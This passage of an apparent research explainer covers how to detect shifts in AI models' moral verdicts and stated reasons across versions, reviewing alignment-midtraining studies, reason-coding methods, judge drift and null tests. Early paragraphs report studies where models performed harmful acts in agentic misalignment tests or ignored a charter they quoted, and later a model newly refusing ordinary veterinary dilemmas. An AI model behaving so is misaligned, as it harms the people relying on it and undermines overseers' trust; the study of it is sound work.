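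The type of training also matters. Baines and colleagues tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of giving it examples to imitate. With ordinary fine-tuning, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% in a Gemma 4 model. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the documents raised it by only 8%, and the model mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the model reasoned in writing, it often used the charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then picked the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

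The agentic misalignment results held up better, though the documents only slowed the change and did not prevent it. Baines and colleagues found that when 2% of the fine-tuning examples contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful acts rose from 6% to 31% if it had trained on the documents, compared with 65% if it had not. At 20%, the documents no longer kept the rate below the 67% of a model without this training. Qwen3-32B returned to its starting rate only when 80% of the examples were contradictory.

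Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) report in *Alignment midtraining for animals* that the advantage from their documents disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction-tuning samples.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a larger test on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents in which an AI chooses the aligned action, and a second trained on the same number in which it chooses the misaligned one. The documents also explained why the AI rejected the alternative. These two copies, and a third that had not trained on the documents, then went through reasoning training on mathematics, coding and similar tasks. On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the three copies still ranked in the expected order. On most of the more realistic conversations, the first two behaved about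 equally well. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly.

At Anthropic, by contrast, the benefit of training on constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning. The results may differ because of the later training, in which Kutasov and colleagues used tasks aimed at harmlessness while OpenAI deliberately left out safety training. The documents also differed. Both sets described fictional AI scenarios, but Anthropic's also discussed the constitution itself.

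A difference in reasons between releases may therefore disappear before it changes any verdicts. If the second version of a model gives new reasons and the third returns to the old ones, a tester who raised an alarm at the second version would have been right about that version but wrong about later ones. Testers would have to track the reasons over several versions to tell a lasting change from a passing one.

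### Forecasting human opinion from arguments

In these experiments, researchers supplied the reasons through training and then observed what the models did. None of the experiments used the models' stated reasons to predict which of their verdicts would change. Social scientists have tried something closer to that kind of prediction with people.

In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) propose that arguments about harm, violence, fairness and liberty sway both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about matters such as authority and purity sway only conservatives. They therefore expect an opinion to gain support over time if it is easier to defend with the arguments that sway both groups.

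To measure this, they asked people a moral question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. The participants then ticked, from a list of general arguments, the ones that justify their own answer and the ones they would expect from the other side. Suppose 50% of participants tick "someone is denied his or her rights" for one opinion and 20% tick it for the opposite opinion. The difference is 0.3. The average of such differences over all the widely accepted arguments is the opinion's *argument advantage*, which runs from −1 to 1. The forecast is

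logit(future support) = logit(current support) + (α + β × argument advantage) × time

Here logit is the logarithm of the odds, and the researchers estimated α and β from past changes in opinion.

They published their forecasts for a large American survey before its next results came out, and those results included 60 of their questions. The forecasts got the direction of change right for 68% of these questions, compared with 60% for extending past trends and 50% for guessing. Their mean squared error was 29.7, compared with 32.7 for forecasting no change, but they only tied with extending past trends on this measure.

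The pandemic had delayed the survey and moved it online, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. Strimling and colleagues also suspected that the protests after the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol had shifted some opinions suddenly. When they left out 14 questions connected with those events, the share of directions forecast correctly rose to 76%, and the forecasts also beat the trends. They had not planned that exclusion in advance, so these results deserve less weight.

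*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory on 33 moral issues, using surveys from 94 societies. How well people could justify a norm in terms of harm, fairness and liberty again predicted how it had changed, and the effect was stronger in societies that rely more on such arguments.

These results give some reason to think that a record of arguments can help predict future verdicts better than the verdicts alone. But the theory assumes that the arguments for each opinion stay the same while the number of people who hold it changes, so these surveys don't test whether a shift in justification comes before a change of opinion. The process also differs, since people in the theory change their minds by hearing each other's arguments, while a model's verdicts change between versions because its developer retrains it.

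## How are a model's stated reasons recorded and compared?

Researchers could count arguments in the surveys of public opinion because everyone ticked items on the same list. Comparing two versions of a model requires similarly uniform records, so both versions have to answer the same cases in the same format, and someone has to sort their reasons into categories.

### Putting the same cases to both versions

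The tester gives both versions the same cases and the same prompt, which should specify whether the model gives its reasons before or after its verdict. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two people or groups. When one group was larger, the models saved it 79% of the time if they reasoned first and 64% of the time if they decided first. They also appealed more to consequences when they explained a decision they had already made. Using a different order for each version would therefore suggest drift even if the two models were identical.

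The name of the reasoning section can also affect whether a model writes its reasoning before or after its decision. When the prompt called the section "Scratchpad", most models wrote it first even when the required format put it second. Samway and colleagues had to rename it "Reasoning" to get the decision first.

The tester then samples each case several times at the same temperature, because a single answer may omit a consideration that the model would mention in another. Samway and colleagues took five answers per dilemma from most models. If a model refused or ignored the format, they asked again, up to ten times in total. Repeated attempts fill gaps in the data but could hide that a new version refuses more often, so the tester should record the number of attempts.

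For each answer, the tester stores the verdict and the full text of the reasons, then codes the reasons by assigning them to categories. The tester can then compare how often each category appears in the two versions' answers to cases where their verdicts agree.

### Letting the model choose from a list

The simplest way to code a model's reasons is to have the model pick them from a list. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) used 500 short cases from ETHICS, a public set of moral test questions, with 100 from each of its five parts. Seven models and five human annotators answered under the same instructions, with three annotators per case. If they judged an action wrong, they selected one or more of ten principles, including harm, truthfulness, promise-keeping, justice and respect. If the case was about an excuse for not doing something, they judged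 whether the excuse was reasonable and chose the main reason from four options: the duty was impossible to fulfil, or the excuse was irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. Two parts collected reasons as free text, which the researchers did not code, so their comparison of reasons covers the other 300 cases.

This method needs no second reader, but a forced choice can create a reason the model would not have given. In one case, someone asks a driver whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and he answers, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the annotators marked it as irrelevant, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Machidon and colleagues conclude that the people considered whether the theft was relevant to the toll, while the models reacted to the theft itself. But stealing a car is both wrong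 and irrelevant to the toll, and each could choose only one answer, so a model that would have mentioned both points in its own words had to drop one.

Another case is harder to explain this way. A person is asked whether he is supposed to walk the dog soon, and he says no, because he walked the dog yesterday. All three annotators marked this excuse as irrelevant. Several models marked it as morally wrong, although walking the dog yesterday was not wrong.

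The list also limits which changes a tester can see. Madur had models choose among six ethical theories, and a model could change its reason from a patient's right to know to a nurse's duty of honesty while still choosing the same theory. A scale of moral development would be even less sensitive, since *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* found that models' answers fell overwhelmingly into the two highest stages of such a scale.

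### Having a second model read the answers

Alternatively, the model can explain itself freely, and a second model, called a *judge*, can label the reasons in the text. Samway and colleagues read roughly 100 responses and drew up a list of 16 reasons. Eight are *consequentialist*, appealing to an act's results, and eight are *deontological*, appealing to duties, rights or rules. In their list, "Max Life Length" favours whoever is expected to live longer, and "Egalitarianism" treats everyone as morally equal. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, listed the reasons it found in each response, starting with the most relevant. When a model chose to save five doctors over five homeless people, citing the doctors' value to society, the judge recorded "Max Future Contribution".

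To check the judge, one graduate student coded 64 responses by hand and another coded eight. The judge's F1 score was 0.82, where 1 would mean it found every reason the students found and no others. This is good agreement, but the sample is small.

The judge chose "Other" only 1.8% of the time on average, so the list suited the car dilemmas. It would not suit the nurse's question, because it has no entry for honesty or a right to information. A tester would need a new list, drawn from both versions' answers. If the list came only from the old version's answers, the judge might put a new reason under "Other" or under the nearest existing label.

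Samway and colleagues also reduce the reasons to a single score:

gap = (C − D) / (C + D + O)

C, D and O are the weighted counts of consequentialist, deontological and other reasons. The first reason the judge lists counts as 1, the second as 1/2 and the third as 1/3. The score runs from −1 to 1. An answer that gives a consequentialist reason first and a deontological one second scores (1 − 1/2) / (1 + 1/2), or 0.33. A model could switch from saving the most lives to saving the longest lives without changing its score, because both reasons are consequentialist. The score also depends on debatable labels. "Save the Vulnerable" counts as deontological, though Samway and colleagues acknowledge that someone might protect vulnerable people to get better results.

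A list of the reasons in an answer may include some the model considered and rejected. A version that writes "she has a right to know, but this would only frighten her" mentions the right without relying on it. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), the judge had to separate the reasons the model gave for its decision from those it mentioned and dismissed. It also had to name the main reason, if there was a clear one, since the main reason can change while the list stays the same.

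### When the judge changes

Developers update judges too, and a change in the judge can be mistaken for a change in the model. Samway and colleagues compared three judges on the answers of nine models. The choice of judge explained 0.5% of the variation in the gap score, while the model that gave the answers explained 98.3%. But they had chosen the nine models for their diverse scores. Two successive versions of one model may differ much less, in which case the judge would account for a larger share of the variation.

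Judges of other kinds of text have changed a great deal between versions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that when Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced version 3.1 as the judge of a fixed set of proposals, 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed, and the new judge gave 93% of all the proposals the same score. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), the share of submitted research papers that Claude Opus and Gemini accepted fell by 52 and 53 percentage points between an earlier and a later version, whereas running the same version again changed the decision on at most five papers. Recognising a reason in a text is probably easier than grading a paper, so these figures may overstate the risk for moral reasons. Even so, a tester who upgrades the judge together with the model cannot tell which one caused a change.

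The simplest precaution is to have one judge code both versions' answers together, in random order and without knowing which version wrote them. If the provider has withdrawn the old judge, the new one has to code the old answers again, so the tester needs their full text. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a method for continuous monitoring that uses items with human labels, called anchors. The anchors and their labels never change, so if the judge's scores on them move, the judge must have changed. In a study of moral reasons, the anchors could be old answers that people have coded.

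### Counting words

A dictionary avoids this problem because it stays the same until someone edits it. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) used one in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* to code reasons by moral foundations theory, which traces moral judgments to a few basic concerns. Their version had six: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, liberty and sanctity. Six models each judged 90 short descriptions of wrongdoing five times and gave a one-sentence justification each time, for a total of 2,700. The descriptions came from a published set, and each describes a violation of a single foundation.

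The researchers first assigned each sentence to the foundation whose keywords appeared most often, which matched the intended foundation 56.0% of the time. A published lexicon, which gives each word a probability of belonging to each foundation, matched it 56.7% of the time. They combined these methods with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that learns which words tend to go with each label, and reported an accuracy of 88.1%.

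Part of this improvement comes from how Oliver and colleagues set up the last stage. They kept the keyword label for 1,903 "easy" sentences and used the classifier only on the other 797. They counted a sentence as easy if its keyword label already matched the intended foundation, so 70% of the sentences were correct by definition. The classifier had to label only about 60% of the rest correctly for the total to reach 88.1%. They also report accuracies of 62% to 76% for the individual models. These average 69%, which is hard to reconcile with the overall 88.1%.

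A more basic problem for detecting drift is that accuracy here means agreement with the foundation that the description was written to violate. Suppose the old version condemns a betrayal as disloyal and the new version condemns it because it hurt someone. The pipeline would count the new answer as an error, although a tester wants to find this kind of change. Testing the pipeline properly would require sentences that people had coded for the reasons they actually contain.

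Word counts also handle negation badly, as Oliver and colleagues acknowledge. "She has a right to know" and "she has no right to know" contain almost the same words. A dictionary is probably most useful as a check on a model judge. If the judge's output shows a large shift but the word counts hardly change, the tester should read some of the answers.

### Scoring the quality of the reasons

Kilov and colleagues scored reasons instead of sorting them. For each case, they asked six models and a group of people to list the morally relevant features, give them weights that add up to 100, explain why each one matters, reach a judgment and say what else they would want to know. About 590 other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of these five dimensions. The researchers turned the choices into a score β for each model or group, using a standard formula for the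 chance that raters prefer A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

Scores are relative to a group of ordinary people, whose score is set at 0. On 12 cases from published collections, GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, which means raters would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. On 12 new cases that mixed relevant features with irrelevant details, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.35, which means raters would prefer its answer about 41% of the time. Professional philosophers did not score significantly higher than ordinary people on any dimension, which raises some doubt about whether these raters could recognise expert moral reasoning.

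Two versions can give different reasons of equal quality, so weights are more useful than quality ratings for detecting drift. If a new version lowers the weight it gives the patient's right to know from 60 to 30, the change is visible even though it still lists the right. However, asking for weights is another kind of forced choice, since the model has to produce numbers even if it would not otherwise have weighed anything. Those numbers also may not match how much each consideration actually affects its verdicts.

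### Measuring the difference

Once the reasons are in categories, the simplest measure is *category share*, the fraction of all the reasons a group gives that fall into one category:

P_G(r) = count_G(r) / (total count of all reasons given by G)

Here G is the group and r is the category. A group's shares make up its profile. Machidon and colleagues compared each model group's profile with the human one, H, using the *mean absolute deviation*, which is the average difference across the categories in the list R:

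Deviation(G) = (1 / |R|) × Σ |P_G(r) − P_H(r)|

One part of the test asks whether someone's expectation is reasonable and offers five reasons. People chose "deserved" 52.0% of the time and "not deserved" 37.3%. The three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, chose "deserved" 44.0% of the time and "not deserved" 46.0%, which are differences of 8.0 and 8.7 points. The other three reasons together account for 10.7% of people's choices and 10.0% of the models', so they add between 0.7 and 20.7 points to the total difference. Dividing that total by five gives an average deviation of between 3.5 and 7.5 points per reason.

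Some of this deviation probably comes from different verdicts. In one case, a person who sold a customer a nice truck thinks he deserves the customer's recommendation. The annotators found this reasonable and chose "deserved", but the frontier models found it unreasonable. The formula counts reasons from every case in that part of the test, including those where the verdicts differ.

The excuse cases are better evidence that annotators and models give different reasons. Annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. The annotators' share for "morally wrong" must therefore be below 37.9%, more than 19 points lower than the models' share. Different verdicts are less likely to explain this gap, because both labels are natural grounds for rejecting an excuse.

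The size of a deviation also depends on how many categories the list has. If 10% of all reasons move from one category to another, the deviation is 10 points on a list of two categories but 2 points on a list of ten. Testers should not compare deviations from lists of different lengths.

When an answer can have several reasons, *Jaccard overlap* compares two answers to the same case. It divides the number of reasons that appear in both by the number that appear in either:

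J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a person selects harm and promise-keeping and a model selects harm and respect, they share one of the three reasons selected between them, so the overlap is 0.33. Machidon and colleagues used this measure for the ten principles. For questions that allowed only one reason, they used the proportion of pairs that chose the same one.

| Reasons compared | Between people | Between frontier models | Between people and all seven models |
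|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, for wrong actions (Jaccard) | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles, for excuses (Jaccard) | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Main reason, for excuses (same choice) | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Main reason, for expectations (same choice) | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

The frontier models' verdicts matched the human majority on 88% to 89% of all the cases. On the principles for excuses, the models overlapped with the annotators by 0.235, and the annotators overlapped with one another by only 0.265, so most of the apparent gap is ordinary disagreement about which principles to name. In every row, the annotators were less similar to the models than to each other, by 0.03 for excuses and by 0.07 to 0.10 in the other rows. These differences are real but modest, and the overlap figures cover four smaller open models as well as the frontier ones.

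### From people and models to two versions

To compare two versions of one model, the tester uses the same formulas with the old version in place of the human annotators:

Deviation(new, old) = (1 / |R|) × Σ |P_new(r) − P_old(r)|

The tester computes the shares only from cases where both versions usually give the same verdict, and only from the answers that give it. Otherwise, a version that changed its verdict on the truck seller would seem to have changed its reasons too. The tester separately counts the cases where the usual verdict changed.

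Shares can mislead if the new version writes longer answers that cite more reasons. Suppose each version gives 100 answers telling the nurse to inform the patient. The old version cites the right to know in 80 of them and the benefit in 20. The new version cites each in 80. The right to know falls from 80% to 50% of the reasons cited, a deviation of 30 points, although the new version cites it as often as before. The tester should also report the fraction of answers that mention each reason. Here, those fractions would show that the new version cites the benefit more often and the right to know equally often.

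Profiles can also hide changes that cancel out. If the old version cites the right in one case and the benefit in another, and the new version does the reverse, the two profiles are identical. The Jaccard overlap is zero in both cases, which reveals the change but not which reason replaced which. To see that, the tester needs a table that pairs the old reason with the new one for each case.

In a comparison of model versions, the counterpart to agreement between people is the overlap between two batches of answers from the same unchanged version. A tester cannot simply reuse the human figure, because the frontier models overlapped with one another more than the people did, despite coming from three different companies, and two versions of one model may normally overlap even more.

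Samway and colleagues have already made this kind of comparison between Tülu 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, and 12 versions of it that each received further preference training on a different dataset. The original's gap score was 0.17, and the later versions' scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.41. Three of the later versions saved the larger group 57% of the time, the same as the original, but their gap scores were 0.07 to 0.10 higher, so they relied more on consequences.

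Those three versions seem to show a shift in justification without a change in verdicts, but the evidence is not conclusive. The 57% is an overall figure, so verdicts on individual dilemmas could have flipped in opposite directions and cancelled out. It also covers only the dilemmas with groups of different sizes, while the gap score covers all 640. The researchers took only three answers per dilemma from these models, so shifts this small could be partly noise.

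## Do stated reasons differ more between versions than within one?

The retrained copies of Tülu 2 appealed to consequences more often than the original did, but the differences could be noise. To judge such a shift, a tester has to know how much an unchanged model's stated reasons vary. A model's choice of words is partly random, and it may appeal to one principle early in an answer and another later. Its answers also depend on how the tester words the question, and sometimes on the week the tester asks it.

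### Asking an unchanged model again

When Madur gave the same model his 100 scenarios three times, the ethical theory it chose varied more often than its judgment. He also compared each model's answers with its reasoning mode on and off. For each scenario, he took the most common judgment and the most common theory from the three runs in each mode. Both modes used the same parameters, so none of the changes he found reflect a new version.

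| Model | Judgments changed | Theories changed | Judgments, as a share of chance | Theories, as a share of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 2% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 2% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 12% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 16% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 18% | 21% |

The models had six theories to choose from but only two judgments, which may be partly why reasons look much less stable than verdicts in the first two columns of percentages. A model that chose uniformly at random would give a different judgment in two runs 50% of the time and a different theory 83% of the time.

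The last two columns of the table make a rough correction for this. At least 75% of the labels in Madur's data were utilitarian or deontological, so suppose those two have shares of 40% and 35%, and the other four have 6.25% each. Two random picks would then differ with probability

1 − (0.40² + 0.35² + 4 × 0.0625²) = 0.70

Dividing the observed rate by 0.70 for theories and by 0.50 for judgments expresses it as a share of the rate expected by chance. Relative to chance, theories still change more often than judgments in all five models, but the gap becomes small for GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5. The correction depends on the assumed shares and on an even split between yes and no. The rates are also imprecise because there are only 100 scenarios. Madur's 95% intervals for GPT-5.5 run from 2% to 11% for judgments and from 5% to 18% for theories.

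Some of the changes in the table would have occurred even if he had left the reasoning mode alone. In the noisiest combination of model and mode, the three samples gave different theories on 22 of the 100 scenarios. If the model gives its usual theory 80% of the time on unstable scenarios and one alternative 20% of the time, three samples from such a scenario disagree 48% of the time, so about 46 scenarios must be unstable. The majority label would differ between two batches of three samples in 19% of those, or eight or nine scenarios. The same calculation gives one or two for the steadiest combination, where only four scenarios varied. The observed changes of 9 to 19 scenarios are above that, so switching reasoning on probably did affect the labels, but in a noisy model much of the apparent effect could be chance.

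The amount of reasoning also varied widely between models when reasoning was switched on. Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens and Qwen3.5 used 2,639, so the rows of the table are not a fair ranking of the models.

### Several theories in one answer

A model can also change its reasons partway through a single answer. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to reason about 1,200 scenarios in four steps: name the moral issue, consider intentions and context, look at the case from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgment. For each step, a second model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, and the theory with the most points counted as dominant. The dominant theory changed between consecutive steps 55% to 58% of the time, and 16% to 18% of answers kept the same dominant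 theory throughout.

These numbers make the models look more erratic than they are. The leading theory at a given step averaged only 24 to 29 of the 100 points, when an even split would give each theory 20, so a shift of a few points can change which theory comes first. The prompt probably caused some of the switching too. All three models leaned towards utilitarianism at the third step, perhaps because the instruction there to consider several perspectives led them to compare benefits and drawbacks. GPT-5 leaned towards deontology at the other three steps, and leaving it only for the third step would count as two switches in three moves.

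The check on the scoring is also weaker than it looks. Human annotators and the model divided the 100 points similarly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.859, where 1 means identical proportions. But a scorer can get a high similarity just by spreading its points evenly. If a human split the points 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0, a scorer that ignored the text and gave every theory 20 points would get 0.82.

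Huang and colleagues do report that switching is somewhat connected to verdicts, since answers with unstable reasoning were 1.29 times as susceptible to persuasive attacks. But if a tester codes the old version's opening step and the new version's conclusion, the two will appear to reason differently even if they are the same model. A change in the length of the reasoning could have a similar effect. When Huang and colleagues left the number of steps open, 61% of answers had four, 27% had five and 8% had three. A new version that tends to write five steps has one more place to switch than one that writes four. Coding only the final justification avoids this, and recording all the points is safer than recording only what scored highest.

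### The form of the question

The verdicts themselves depend on the format of the question. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four models 1,200 versions of their Reddit dilemmas, each in three formats. One asked for an explanation before the verdict, another moved the instructions into the system message, and the last gave only the dilemma and let the model reply freely. Verdicts under the structured formats agreed 67.6% of the time, and all three formats produced the same verdict only 35.7% of the time. By comparison, a model's verdicts varied on 4% to 13% of dilemmas when it answered the same prompt three times.

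The 35.7% includes some classification error, because a model had to assign each free reply one of five verdicts, and two human annotators agreed on those assignments only 66.1% of the time. The 67.6% required no such classification, but it comes from a sample chosen to contain equal numbers of four verdicts. GPT-4.1 had therefore found nobody at fault in a quarter of the cases, and those verdicts were the easiest to flip. The formats would probably agree more often in an ordinary set of dilemmas. All four models are also old now, and the study measured verdicts, so it doesn't show how much the explanations changed with the format.

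A model may favour the word "no" when answering yes-or-no questions, whatever their content. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang (2026; not the Huang who worked with Kwak and An) put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models in more than a million separate requests. Some questions asked whether the model approved of an action, and others whether it opposed the same action. A consistent respondent who says yes to one should say no to the other. Huang scores departures from this on a scale from −1 (always says no) to 1 (always says yes). With reasoning off and "yes" printed before "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91, Sonnet 4.6 scored −0.27 and Sonnet 5 scored 0.07.

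A verdict can appear to change between versions when only a habit of answering no has disappeared. Suppose a tester asked whether the nurse should tell her patient, and Sonnet 4.5 said no while Sonnet 5 said yes. Sonnet 4.5 might also have said no if asked whether the nurse should keep quiet. The different answers would then reflect the lost habit, with no change in what either version thinks about patients. Huang found that this problem largely goes away when models state their decision in their own words and a judge model classifies it. Two judges from different companies agreed on 99.3% of these decisions, and when both found a clear decision, they always chose the same side.

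### The same name in June and August

An old version may not be a completely fixed reference point for testers, even though its parameters do not change. According to Anthropic's documentation, the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but the surrounding software, such as safety filters and the system that routes requests, can change and cause minor differences.

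Huang found larger differences than that suggests when he compared answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June with answers to matching questions in August. When he requested a low level of reasoning, the model reasoned in 59% of its answers in June and in none in August. With reasoning off, the effect of the options' printed order on the answer shrank by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091, although this rests on only 11 matched groups of questions. The effect of asking "approve" or "oppose" stayed at −0.273. The model also began to refuse two veterinary dilemmas it had previously answered. Huang could not tell which part of the service was responsible for the changes.

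Madur tested the same model with reasoning on and off. The moral theory it gave changed on 9% of scenarios, while its judgment changed on 1%. A tester who requested a low level of reasoning in both months could have found a similar pattern because the model reasoned before answering in one month and not the other, and could have mistaken it for early drift.

Anyone comparing a new version with stored answers from an old one should therefore rerun some of the cases on the old version the same day they test the new one. If the old version's answers have changed, the stored ones are no longer a safe baseline. Testers can't do this check once the provider has withdrawn the old version, so they need to collect repeated samples over several weeks while it is still available.

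### How a null test separates change from noise

A null test compares two samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise, and the difference between two versions has to be larger than this noise before it suggests drift.

The test is necessary because most measures of difference are never negative, so noise pushes them above zero. Suppose the old version mentions the right to know in exactly half of its answers about the nurse. The share of answers that mention it will differ between two batches from this version by about 18 percentage points on average if each batch has ten answers, and by about 6 points if each has 100. A 15-point difference between versions could therefore easily be noise with ten answers each, but is probably real with 100. The null test must also use batches of the same size as the comparison between versions.

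Huang's study includes a null test on verdicts, in which he sent identical prompts to three models again after days or weeks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two. GPT-5.6 Luna did so only 85.6% of the time after 3 to 14 days. A 10% rate of flipped answers would be a strong sign of change in either Claude model but less than ordinary noise in Luna, so a threshold set for one model can be badly wrong for another.

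The models' average positions changed much less between runs than their individual answers did. Positions were scored from −1 to 1, with one end meaning that a model always follows a moral rule and the other that it always accepts a harm for the greater good. None of the three models' averages moved by more than 0.007 between runs. Luna changed 755 of its 5,251 usable answers, but the changes in the two directions almost cancelled out.

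Testers often shuffle the answers to decide whether the difference between versions exceeds noise. For each case, the tester pools both versions' answers and randomly relabels them "old" or "new". The tester then recalculates the difference between the two groups and repeats the whole process several thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a difference as large as the real one, noise is an unlikely explanation. With a list of 20 reasons, testing each at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm per comparison, even between identical models. To avoid that, the tester can record the largest change across the whole list in each shuffle and compare the real changes with those.

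The shuffling has to stay within each case, because cases differ from one another far more than versions do. Almost any model will mention the right to know when a nurse asks about a late tablet, and almost none will when someone asks about a broken promise to a friend. Suppose there are *n* cases, the rate at which a version mentions the right varies across them with a standard deviation σ, and the two versions' rates have a correlation *r*. The uncertainty in the average change, measured by its standard error, is

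√(2σ² / n) if each version answers different cases

√(2σ²(1 − r) / n) if both versions answer the same ones

With 100 cases, σ = 0.30 and *r* = 0.9, the standard error is 4.2 percentage points in the unpaired design and 1.3 in the paired one. If the new version mentioned the right 8 points less often, the drop would be 1.9 standard errors in the unpaired design, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and 6 in the paired design, well above it. The paired design takes the same number of answers, but the tester must give both versions the same cases and record which answer belongs to which case.

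Collecting more answers per case cannot replace collecting more cases. Huang made 1.35 million requests but calculated his uncertainty from at most 18 dilemmas, because even a million answers about 18 situations are weak evidence of how a model handles a nineteenth. The wording needs to vary too. He asked for ratings of each dilemma in 24 equivalent forms, and in the typical set-up about 90% of the variation between forms came from the form itself and only about 10% from random sampling. A null test that repeats one prompt therefore measures how stable the answers to that prompt are. If the new version happens to react differently to one phrase in it, the test will show a change that might not appear with a different phrasing. Using the same several wordings for both versions guards against this.

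### What researchers have found across versions

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, compared three successive generations of four open models, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They gave every generation the same 200 questions from each of five tests, which cover truthfulness, social bias, toxic language and when to refuse a request. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points between one generation and the next, and nearly half of the changes were decreases. Qwen's truthfulness score dropped from 51.3% to 24.7% between its second and third generations, while Gemma's score on one of the social bias tests rose from 30.3% to 65.0%.

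To estimate how much of this was noise, they pooled each model line's results on each test across the three generations and simulated what would happen if every generation had the same chance of answering correctly. The simulated scores changed by 2.2 points on average, and the observed changes were 3.6 times as large. This ratio is only a rough guide because the simulation treats each answer as independent. The generations all faced the same questions, which reduces the noise, and each model answered each question under three related prompts, which increases it.

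Fan and colleagues could not run a paired test between model generations because they had kept only the total scores. Mistral's truthfulness score, for example, rose only from 50.8% to 51.2% between the first two generations, but these could have answered almost every question alike or got almost entirely different questions right. The audit used small models with no more than 12 billion parameters, and some generations were larger than the ones before. It measured accuracy on fixed tests and did not record the models' reasons.

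Huang's published ratings allow a paired comparison on moral questions, although he did not design the study for this. The models rated how acceptable each of two courses of action was, and the difference between the ratings gives a position from −1 (favouring the moral rule) to 1 (favouring the greater good). The table below compares these positions on 18 dilemmas for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, all with reasoning off. It also compares Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 with themselves at a low reasoning setting. At the low setting, they wrote no reasoning in 96.5% and 99.1% of their answers respectively, so the two settings are almost the same and the comparison is an approximate null test.

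| Comparison | Average change per dilemma | Change in the overall average | Dilemmas that changed sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 5 of 18 |
| Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 | 0.17 | −0.09 | 5 of 18 |
| Sonnet 4.6, off to low | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0 of 18 |
| Sonnet 5, off to low | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1 of 18 |

The change from one version to the next was about four to eight times as large as the change within a version. Most of the positions that changed sides had been close to the middle, but not all of them. In one dilemma about medicine, the position moved from 0.34 in Sonnet 4.5 to −0.22 in Sonnet 4.6.

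Between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, shifts in opposite directions cancelled out, so the averages alone would have made the two versions look alike.

These are ratings of actions, so they are closer to verdicts than to stated reasons. There are also only eighteen dilemmas, and several are variants of the same story. Still, the ratings show that successive versions of a commercial model can differ on moral questions by much more than noise, so there were changes that stated reasons might have signaled in advance.

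Bhatia and colleagues use two measures to compare the copies they saved during training. *Drift magnitude* is the change in the probability of a stance, such as supporting immigration, between the start and end of a training stage. *Drift time* is the fraction of the training steps the model takes to get close to its highest or lowest probability for that stance.

The size of the drift depended on both the data and the method. The 0.38 jump in one model's neutral answers about immigration came from fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and the probability of support by 0.15. In preference training on a single dataset, SimPO raised support on climate change by 0.27, while direct preference optimization raised it by 0.01 and raised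 opposition by 0.10. Two updates that a developer describes the same way, as preference training on the same data, can therefore change a model's positions differently.

Bhatia and colleagues measured stances, which are again closer to verdicts than to reasons. But each saved copy wrote out its answers in full, so a judge could also code the reasons in them. If, for example, the share of answers that appeal to fairness settled after 10% of the training steps and the stance settled after 30%, the reasons would have settled earlier by 20% of the run.

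None of these studies measured how many versions earlier stated reasons change than verdicts do. Fan and colleagues recorded scores, Huang recorded ratings and answers, and Bhatia and colleagues recorded stances. Samway and colleagues did record reasons, but from 12 alternative retrained copies of Tülu 2 rather than a series of releases. So there is evidence that verdicts and ratings differ more between versions than within one, and evidence of how much stated reasons vary within one. But none of these studies measured how much stated reasons differ between successive releases on the same cases and compared the result with a null test. Until someone does, stated reasons could lead verdicts by several versions, one, or none.

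### What an alarm proves

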